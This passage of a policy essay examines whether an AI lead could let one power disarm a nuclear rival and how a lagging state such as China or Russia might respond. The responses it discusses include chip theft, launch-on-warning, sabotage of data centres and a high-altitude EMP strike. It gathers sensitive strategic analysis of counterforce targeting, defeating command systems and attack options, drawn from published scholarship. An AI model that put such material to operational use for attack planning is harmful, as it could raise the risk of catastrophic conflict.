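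In a footnote, Amodei recommends that nuclear-armed democracies make their deterrents more secure, though he warns that nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI. In another, he notes that an attacker might call a democracy's bluff, because it's unclear whether a government would use nuclear weapons to stop a swarm of drones. He adds that if countries judge the deterrent's effectiveness differently, this "might alter the game theory of nuclear conflict in a destabilizing manner".

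He doesn't explain how, but it is easy to think of an example. Suppose Washington believes its AI can find nearly all of China's mobile missiles, while Beijing believes it can find only half. Washington might make a harsh demand and expect Beijing to give in, but Beijing might trust its deterrent and refuse. It would be just as dangerous for Beijing to overestimate American AI, because it might then put its missiles on a hair trigger or strike first to escape a disarming attack that Washington could not have carried out.

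Amodei describes these weaknesses from the point of view of a democracy facing an AI-armed autocracy, but they would also exist if the positions were reversed. China has submarines, human operators and warning satellites too. If Amodei isn't confident that the American deterrent would survive a Chinese "country of geniuses", Chinese leaders, who have far fewer warheads, have at least as much reason to doubt that theirs would survive an American one.

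Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in the world. A competent official, he writes, would probably call this the most serious national security threat "in a century, possibly ever". He wants to make American policymakers less complacent, but an official in Beijing or Moscow could see the same threat in a data centre in Texas.

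He also argues that the only defence against powerful AI is comparably powerful AI, since drones, cyberdefences and the rest will be only as good as the systems that design them. This is a good argument for keeping democracies at the frontier. But he first recommends selling China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, which he thinks may be the most important single step. By his own reasoning, this would deny China the only defence against powerful AI.

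Amodei comes closest to addressing this problem in his remark about game theory, which would apply to either side. When he discusses seizing power, he doesn't consider what a nuclear-armed autocracy would do if it had the same doubts about its deterrent as he has about America's. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second-greatest danger, after the Chinese Communist Party, but he mainly worries that they would turn the technology on their own citizens. His list doesn't name Russia, which would presumably fall among the undemocratic countries without leading AI companies, a group he considers a much smaller risk. Like Aschenbrenner, he judges such countries by their AI, without considering Russia's nuclear arsenal.

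Amodei's view of how quickly AI would improve also changed between the two essays. In 2024 he thought that AI would help to build better AI, but that experiments and other physical limits would make the effect smaller than people imagined. In 2026 he worried about a "runaway advantage" in which each generation of AI designs the next and nobody can catch the leader. A rival can wait to see whether the offer improves if the lead is growing slowly, but waiting is much riskier if the lead might become impossible to close.

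Amodei thought in January that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop. But he thought chip controls could delay them by a few years, and that democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully and still win comfortably. He expects China to keep racing and eventually make its own chips, which would end the delay. He doesn't consider that a rival could use those years to do something other than race.

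### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a policy paper with figures for the lead this strategy might produce. *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures for American and Chinese AI. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, Washington fails to act and China stays only a few months behind. Much of the difference depends on two Chinese workarounds: obtaining American chips, by smuggling them or renting them in foreign data centres, and *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, since its models are among those that Chinese laboratories copy.

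Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, expects AI to fit about a century of progress into a decade. If that held for weapons, which is a big assumption, the lead would amount to 10 to 20 years of weapons progress. Twenty years is the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. In Anthropic's good scenario, the gap is still growing.

Anthropic expects China to behave better if the United States gains a large lead in AI. In the good scenario, America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression", and it gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. Anthropic also thinks talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It wants less from China than Amodei did in 2024, when he hoped that adversaries would eventually give up competing altogether. Beijing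 doesn't use or threaten force to stop the United States from pulling ahead in either scenario, and China's nuclear arsenal doesn't come up.

The claim about deterrence is right about one kind of war. A government tempted to attack because it expects an easy win will be deterred if its opponent gets stronger. In the terms used above, the American advantage lowers *F*. But a preventive attack has a different motive. An advantage that has not yet arrived lowers *C*, the value of staying in the competition, before it lowers *F* much. For a while, then, a growing lead might deter opportunists, which is the only effect Anthropic considers, while also giving a frightened rival more reason to act.

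In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic's paper quotes this to show how far ahead America could get. The remark is also limited evidence that a rival would find such a lead alarming, though one analyst doesn't speak for China's leadership.

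Anthropic also thinks that China's government could deploy a new AI capability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. Chinese planners would presumably expect the same of the American government. If Beijing accepted this estimate rather than Aschenbrenner's two years, it would think it had much less time between learning of an American breakthrough and facing the results.

A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude from Anthropic's paper that China has a deadline for using force, because the paper describes a closing window in which America could "lock in" its lead and gives 2026 as the probable breakaway year. The paper's most reassuring idea is that the competition will be an "ongoing contest for advantage". Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests that one side will win conclusively. If Anthropic is right, there may never be a day when China's position suddenly becomes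 hopeless, so China would never have such a deadline.

### Marines against swordsmen

A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* filled in the details of the coalition. It divides up an imaginary country of 100 million geniuses: 10 million for military strategy, 10 million for making drones, 10 million for weapons research, and so on. Amodei thinks that if a nation had no powerful AI, or even had AI three years behind, facing such a country could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A two-year lead that was still growing could reach three years fairly soon.

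The coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another, jointly produce drones and cyberdefences, coordinate their safety rules, and spread AI's economic benefits. Each would keep its sovereignty, but all would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Amodei would start with democracies and then admit less similar countries willing to meet the standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it didn't, the coalition would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside.

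The most promising word there is "contain". During the Cold War, the United States contained the Soviet Union for four decades without being able to disarm it, and both countries survived. If Amodei means something similar, a rival could stay outside the coalition, grow relatively poorer and still be safe behind its nuclear weapons. But this is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, because China, unlike the swordsmen, could destroy San Diego. Either the comparison leaves out nuclear weapons, in which case it exaggerates what a three-year lead would achieve, or it assumes that the leader could overcome them, in which case containment would depend entirely on the leader's restraint. The essay doesn't make clear which, and it doesn't discuss sabotage or a rival's deterrent.

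### From "untenable" to "we should try"

Amodei's view of slowing AI development changed considerably in 2026. In June, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower development if other countries agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Such a pause would require both the United States and China to take part, and a way to verify it, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. In July, Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

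By September, Amodei had become more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script within two days.

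This is one of the few direct reactions to the strategy from the government it is meant to persuade. A ministry's public statement is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear or would accept. Still, this one suggests that asking for chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay makes the slowdown easy to dismiss as a way of keeping China behind.

In a post on 6 December, Amodei said the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chances of that "very low" but added "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei wants the freeze to be global and verifiable. But Amodei doubts an agreement would last and prefers a mixture of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes'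 *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

In January he couldn't see how anyone would persuade autocracies to stop, so this is a real change. Reports of his post mention only time for safety research as the purpose, but it also matters for the nuclear problem. If both sides froze their AI before it could threaten submarines and mobile missiles, the weaker side would keep its deterrent and lose its main reason to act first. Beijing would have to decide whether that was worth accepting second place for as long as the freeze lasted. Continued chip controls would make second place look more permanent, which would make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the freeze.

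### The security dilemma and Amodei's best reply

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a 2026 article in Current Affairs, argues that Amodei has misunderstood what makes a country dangerous. It objects that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people, and doesn't show that the country threatens anyone else. The article points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's AI. It says anyone serious about the military threat would ask whether a country is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic.

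This isn't entirely fair to Amodei, who also worries about conquest. His worst case is a dictatorship that uses AI first to control its own people and then to dominate the rest of the world. He could add that waiting for proof of aggression would be reckless if the aggressor might by then be unbeatable.

But the article's distinction does expose a weakness in Amodei's argument. He sorts countries by their form of government, and tends to treat the same capability as a threat when autocracies have it and as protection when democracies do. China's leaders will not feel safer just because the country that might be able to find their submarines holds free elections, particularly when its companies and officials talk about containing China. They will prepare for what that country could do, which is how a security dilemma works.

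Amodei's best reply is probably that the dilemma exists whatever America does. If democracies held back and China didn't, the United States, Japan and Taiwan would be the ones afraid. Somebody is going to be ahead, and he would rather it were governments restrained by courts, elections and a free press. He can also point out that his coalition is open to newcomers, that he wants limits on what democracies do with AI, and that he now supports a verified pause if China will join.

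I grant him most of this as a case for staying ahead, but it doesn't help predict what a rival will do when it falls behind. Elections and courts might restrain an American president, but Beijing would have to trust them with its survival. Amodei could reduce the problem by saying that the coalition should leave its rivals' second-strike forces alone. His stated aim is to stop autocracies from conquering or undermining democracies, which doesn't obviously require the ability to disarm them. He hasn't proposed such a promise, though, and it would be hard to make one believable.

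### How Amodei differs from Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner wants the American government to run the project, with the leading laboratories more or less merged and close allies helping, while Amodei wants sovereign democracies to work with private companies. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. Beijing might find his coalition harder to deal with, because so many members would have to keep any promise the coalition made. But the coalition would also have more members able to object to an attack.

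Amodei would also start bargaining earlier than Aschenbrenner, who would make his offer to China once it was clear that America was going to win. Amodei would share benefits with a growing circle of countries from the beginning, so a rival could see how the coalition treated its new members before deciding whether to trust it. However, he expects the "worst adversaries" to join last, after everyone else has joined and competing is no longer worthwhile. China and Russia would therefore still decide late, when they were weaker and more isolated.

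Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ most on sabotage. Aschenbrenner expects a losing rival to consider destroying American data centres, and he would threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei mentions sabotage by autocracies once, as something that strength would protect democracies from. The Chinese misconduct he and Anthropic have since written about is largely chip smuggling, hacking and the copying of American models. Smuggling and copying are ways of catching up, so a government that had decided it couldn't catch up would have less use for them.

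## Could an AI lead take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power, and Amodei worries that powerful AI might. Neither explains in much detail how a country would do it, though the strength of the threat in both plans depends on whether it could. On present evidence, the doubters have the stronger technical argument, but their case is stronger for Russia than for China and depends on the defender having time to respond.

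### Accuracy and the case for counterforce

The worry is older than the current AI boom. In 2017 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better computers were opening a new era of *counterforce*, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. According to Press's 2023 paper, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now. Their typical miss distance has fallen from 183 metres to about 120. Planners also used to avoid sending more than two warheads at one silo, because the first explosions could wreck the later warheads, but greater accuracy has largely removed that problem. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, a third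 warhead raises the chance of destroying the silo to about 99 per cent.

More accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads. A warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands twice as close can destroy the same target with an eighth of the explosive power. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Leaders might then be more willing to order one.

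Silos are the easier targets because rivals already know where they are. An attacker has to find submarines and mobile launchers before striking them, and AI could help most with that search.

### Finding submarines

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are among the main doubters that an AI lead could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They wrote "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" for Foreign Affairs in 2025 and discussed each way AI might threaten retaliation in an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026. They explain that submarine hunters have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Because water blocks radar, they mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

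To find submarines, AI would have to get much better at combining faint clues from sonar, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and slight surface wakes that satellites might detect. Pimpale imagines constellations of radar and laser satellites that spot submarines and fleets of underwater drones that follow them. Following submarines looks harder than spotting them. Winter-Levy points out that most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters where the rival could interfere with them.

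A rival could jam the sensors used to track its submarines, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home, where their navies can protect them. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, passes on a suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia and Qinghai in China. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

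In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected by the time the submarine retired.

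This example is an illustration rather than a forecast, and even with faster science, someone would still have to build the sensors, put them in the sea and maintain them. But it shows why relying on submarines may be riskier than it looks. A navy keeps a hull for about forty years and can't redesign it whenever a rival finds a better way to detect it, so it would have to rely on quicker remedies such as decoys and different patrol routes.

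The Cold War offers some support for both sides. Press writes that at times the United States was tracking and trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that Moscow often didn't know how bad its position was. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of an arsenal can become the most vulnerable without any sign of it. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy had such an advantage for a while, helped by noisy Soviet boats and the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but says it was never large enough for a disarming strike.

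Two critics of Lieber and Press's 2017 argument replied that it gave no valid technical basis for doubting that American submarines would survive. The exchange appears in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019). The reply offers Beijing limited reassurance, because China has fewer missile submarines than America and they have a reputation for being noisier.

### Tracking mobile missiles

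AI seems better suited to tracking missile launchers on trucks. American satellites and listening posts already collect more data than human analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of training images. If the software could narrow down the area where a launcher might be, an attacker could cover that area with fewer nuclear warheads, even without knowing the launcher's exact location.

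Better surveillance could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to target to destroy a mobile launcher. On open ground, a launcher that can travel at speed *v* and has been out of sight for a time *t* could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 60 kilometres an hour, that circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, but only about 80 after five minutes. The defender can enlarge the area by driving faster, since doubling the speed quadruples it, and a single gap in satellite coverage can undo a lot of good tracking.

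Thomas MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies underestimated mobile missiles by assuming their owners would operate them badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect the missiles today, and technical countermeasures could keep them safe into the near future. Some remedies are very cheap, such as the netting over roads and dummy launchers that Lalwani mentions, and neither of these requires the defender to have good AI.

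These methods protect a launcher that is out on the road, but one parked at its base on an ordinary day is close to being a fixed target. Press also warns against testing each sensor separately and concluding that the whole system can't work. The Americans who hunted Soviet submarines spent years learning their habits, watched the places they had to pass through, and practised on real patrols. AI should be good at learning habits, so the best defence is probably to have fewer of them. Fearon notes that if a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't know the result in advance.

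AI may also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks it could make military deception so effective that it becomes a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Press replies that machine learning is good at picking out subtle patterns from noise. The question can't be settled yet because the outcome depends on whose AI is better. A defender with much worse AI would have to rely more on simple methods such as camouflage nets and randomized movements.

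### Missile defence

An attacker with a good enough missile shield wouldn't have to find all of its rival's nuclear weapons. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives the example of Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which he says the defenders stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. That was a great success against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the remaining 1 per cent could have destroyed three cities.

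Defending the United States is also a much bigger job than defending Israel. Warheads from Russia or China would arrive within about 30 minutes, travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound, perhaps among large numbers of decoys. AI could predict their paths faster and get better at telling real warheads from decoys. But it would need good data on the decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals could hide that data or run misleading missile tests. He cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

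The most detailed recent assessment is the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), by Sam Lair and Jeffrey Lewis. It concerns interceptors that wait in orbit and hit a missile while its engines are still burning. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by, and at any moment most interceptors are over other parts of the Earth. Lair and Lewis estimate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites would then fall out of orbit and need replacing. Lair and Lewis also conclude that Russia and China could easily acquire highly effective countermeasures.

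Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for much less than the defender must spend to stop them. He expects AI to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender would still need extra interceptors to deal with decoys and to make up for those in the wrong place. Pimpale also asks what would happen if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold cut.

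Even a tenfold cut in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's figures. He examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories, materials and parts. He argues that parts would also get cheaper, because much of their price covers engineering and testing. He is therefore probably right that costs would fall and too confident about how much.

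A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is already working on its Poseidon torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory beforehand, noting that governments have had little success keeping out drugs.

### Interfering with command and warning systems

An attacker might also try to block the launch of nuclear weapons rather than destroy them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most likely way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Press recalls an American nuclear expert who wished that enemies would let their weapons receive navigation updates in flight, because "we'd be in there in a minute".

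The people who design nuclear command systems expect attacks on them. America's system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Governments can cut the most important computers off from outside networks and run backups on different software, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, too deep for even a large warhead to destroy. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with random codes on paper. Even a highly intelligent attacker cannot deduce a truly random code that its owners keep secret and never reuse. Cutting leaders off from their forces might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister can tell the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country, and Russia has its semi-automatic Perimeter system.

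A cyberattack could probably do no more than buy time for the rest of the strike. The attacker couldn't safely test it on the real network beforehand, since the victim might notice and conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning. Pimpale is more hopeful than Winter-Levy about disarming a rival, but he also thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright. He expects AI to help an attacker delay its warnings or make its operators trust it less. This could easily backfire, because officers who don't trust their warning system may assume they are under nuclear attack.

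Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones would attack the nuclear weapons directly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney considers tiny drones that temporarily block the launch mechanisms with small explosions. He doubts that they would reach every weapon. He thinks dozens of warheads might still work and that their owner would probably fire them.

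### One hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
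| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 launchers would almost certainly suffer retaliation. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all of them, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one.

The attacker would also need to know that its odds were that good. To be 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than one launcher in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a miss. Fearon similarly argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it in the real world, and he doesn't see how even a very intelligent machine could reliably estimate its chance of success. The practice that Press describes partly addresses this problem, because a navy can test whether it can follow submarines, but not whether it can destroy all of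 them, along with all the trucks and silos, in the same few minutes.

Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds. Press thinks defences are starting to offer a real possibility of stopping the few weapons that survive a first strike. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 61 per cent in the first row of the table, and from 37 per cent to 90 per cent in the second. These odds probably help to explain why Russia and China object to Golden Dome.

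All these figures assume that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which isn't true if they share a weakness. Suppose all 100 launchers need orders from one command network, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of shutting it down for long enough to destroy them. Then either no launchers can fire or all 100 can, depending on whether the attack on the network works. The average number that can fire is still five, as in the first row, but the chance that none can is 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

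The attacker can also have a shared weakness. If one kind of decoy fools the software that finds the launchers, the strike may miss most of them at once. In the network example, the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of facing all 100 launchers, which should terrify a sane government, but a 95 per cent chance of complete success is far more tempting than a 0.6 per cent chance. So a defender may gain more from a second, separate command network than from another 20 missiles on the first one.

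Some strategists don't accept that one surviving warhead means failure. American policy has long included *damage limitation*, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. This makes some sense for a president who believes that a nuclear war is about to start anyway, but much less for one trying to force a deal in peacetime, who would be risking San Francisco to make China sign an agreement about AI.

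### How much time the defender would have

Most of the doubters' replies depend on the defender taking action, such as building decoys, adding networks or changing its patrols. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the defender may be vulnerable for a time, even though it could have protected itself with a few more years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, argues that progress has always been slow enough for rivals to strengthen their deterrents, and that automated military research would leave them too little time.

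An attacker would need time too. It could not launch thousands of interceptors or fill the sea with sensors without other countries noticing, and armed forces take a long time to trust new equipment. A sudden improvement in AI's ability to analyse the data that the United States already collects is more worrying. That could happen inside a data centre, and Winter-Levy concedes that China might not know about it. Even then, an American president would have to trust an AI assessment that every weapon had been found.

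China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller and, in peacetime, probably mostly in storage. But China is also in a good position to fix this, since it is rich and already expanding its force. Despite his warnings, Press thinks a country can still build a survivable arsenal without launching on warning or starting an arms race. He recommends mixing mobile and hardened weapons, because an attacker then has to solve several different problems at once.

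Aschenbrenner could reply that these arguments cover only technology people can already imagine, while superintelligence would invent things they can't. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If AI can do anything that physics allows, he says, the only sensible policy is to try to stop everyone from building it. He is right that a government can't plan around unlimited powers, but he is too confident in concluding that AI will not undo the nuclear revolution. His argument shows only that disarming a well-prepared state would be very hard and that the attacker could hardly be sure of success.

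### The dilemma about the stick

If a rival can still retaliate, AI superiority can't force it to surrender. Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

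A large AI lead would still give democracies some leverage. A country with much better AI could win a limited war over territory that its rival didn't care about very much, or become so rich that other countries preferred to side with it. But under the proposed deal, China would have to give up competing in a technology that its leaders may think will decide whether their regime survives. They would probably take very large risks rather than accept that.

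If a rival may lose its ability to retaliate, the democracies' threats become frightening enough to make it comply, but also frightening enough to provoke an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that either deterrence holds and the winner of the AI race doesn't get to rule the others, or it is going to fail and the others have reason to take very large risks before it does. Pruet and colleagues add that the weaker side has more reason to strike first if it expects a sudden and decisive jump in its rival's AI than if it expects gradual improvement.

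All of this depends on what the rival's leaders believe, and they could be wrong. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the actual rate of AI progress matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect from it. The experts' doubts may not reassure these leaders. Delaney thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, but he estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. Press notes that even AI sceptics accept that AI will make the operators of nuclear forces less confident that their weapons would survive.

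If Beijing wrongly feared that the United States could find its submarines, Washington would have trouble reassuring it, because Washington can't easily prove that it lacks this ability. If Washington really could find them, it couldn't use the ability to persuade Beijing to make a deal while keeping it secret. Revealing it to gain leverage would also tell China which weapons to protect, or to use before losing them.

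## What could a rival do before the lead becomes decisive?

A rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent has many options between signing a deal and starting a nuclear war. It could use several at once, and would probably begin with those least likely to bring retaliation. China has a wider range of peaceful options than Russia because it has an AI industry and the money to expand its arsenal.

### Catching up and protecting the arsenal

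The mildest response is to spy more and build faster. A stolen model could close much of the gap at once. The thief would risk little beyond sanctions, expelled diplomats and tighter security, since governments already expect each other to spy. But Delaney points out that even with the same models, China might stay behind the United States because it has less computing power to run them. A crash programme to build data centres and chip factories would help, but it would take years. Theft might help Russia design weapons but wouldn't make it a competitor.

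A rival can also make its nuclear weapons harder to destroy. China could build more missiles, load the warheads it now stores, and keep more launchers and submarines on patrol. Russia already has plenty of warheads and would gain more from decoys, patrols and spare command networks. These steps directly address the fear of a disarming strike without attacking anyone. The United States would most likely respond by building more missiles and interceptors. Loading warheads looks prudent in a calm period but looks like preparation to fire in a crisis. A bigger arsenal also wouldn't help a government that mainly feared AI-driven propaganda or economic decline.

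If leaders stopped trusting their weapons to survive an attack, they could plan to launch on warning, or let junior commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. Both changes are quick and cheap, and an attacker could no longer count on destroying the missiles on the ground. Nobody would retaliate for a change of procedure, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 per cent a year, it would be nearly 10 per cent over a decade. Russia has long had such options and China is developing them, so both could come to depend on warning systems that a more advanced AI might be able to fool.

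### Sabotage, Taiwan and open attack

Delaney ranks the ways China might attack an American AI project, and thinks each is much less likely than the one before. The first is cyberattacks on data centres and on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The second is physical sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or blow up a data centre. The rest are, in order, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States.

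Covert sabotage might gain a rival a few months, and the victim might never prove who did it. If the victim did find out, the danger would be hard to judge. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that in 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Russia and China both have capable hackers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use them for sabotage, because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

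China could also target Taiwan's chip factories. A blockade or an invasion could cut off America's supply of new processors for years. America would keep the chips it already has, so this would work better for slowing a race early on than for stopping one near the end. China would risk a war with the United States and lose the chips it gets from the same factories. Russia couldn't blockade Taiwan, but it could cause trouble in Europe at the same time. Delaney adds that once fighting had broken out over Taiwan, attacks on data centres in America would seem less outlandish.

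Open strikes on data centres now have a precedent. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Attacking the American mainland is much harder. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and gives this as one reason to doubt threats of such attacks. Russian bombers and submarines could fire conventional cruise missiles at some of the American targets, but Americans watching the missiles approach couldn't tell whether the warheads were conventional or nuclear.

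Even a successful strike might not delay a country's AI programme for long. Suppose the country's stock of AI chips grows two and a half times a year, and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the chip factories alone. If deliveries continued as planned, the country would regain its old stock in a little over eight months. Rebuilding the data centres and power supplies would take longer, but the government could take chips from other users and give them to the leading laboratory. To delay the programme by years rather than months, the attacker would have to hit the factories as well, or keep bombing.

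A nuclear threat is easier to make than any of these moves. It might win a pause or serious negotiations, but if Washington ignored it, the leader who made it would have to back down or act. Russia has made many such threats over Ukraine. A Chinese threat would be hard to reconcile with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. An American president might therefore mistake a real threat for a bluff.

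The most extreme option is nuclear use. Delaney describes a few warheads exploding in the upper atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that could damage power grids and electronics across the continental United States and set AI back by years. He doubts that American defences could intercept all of them. Such an attack would kill few people immediately, though a long blackout could kill many. The United States would still have its missile submarines, and its president would have strong reasons to retaliate with them. Russia has the arsenal for such an attack and a more permissive nuclear doctrine than China's. China would have to break its sixty-year-old promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and would invite an attack from a much larger force.

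### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to turn these threats into a stable policy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the policy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or *MAIM*. They predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and they want governments to organise that threat to deter anyone from making one.

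The argument starts with a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They would rather disable the project than wait for its owner to turn it into a weapon. On this view, an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

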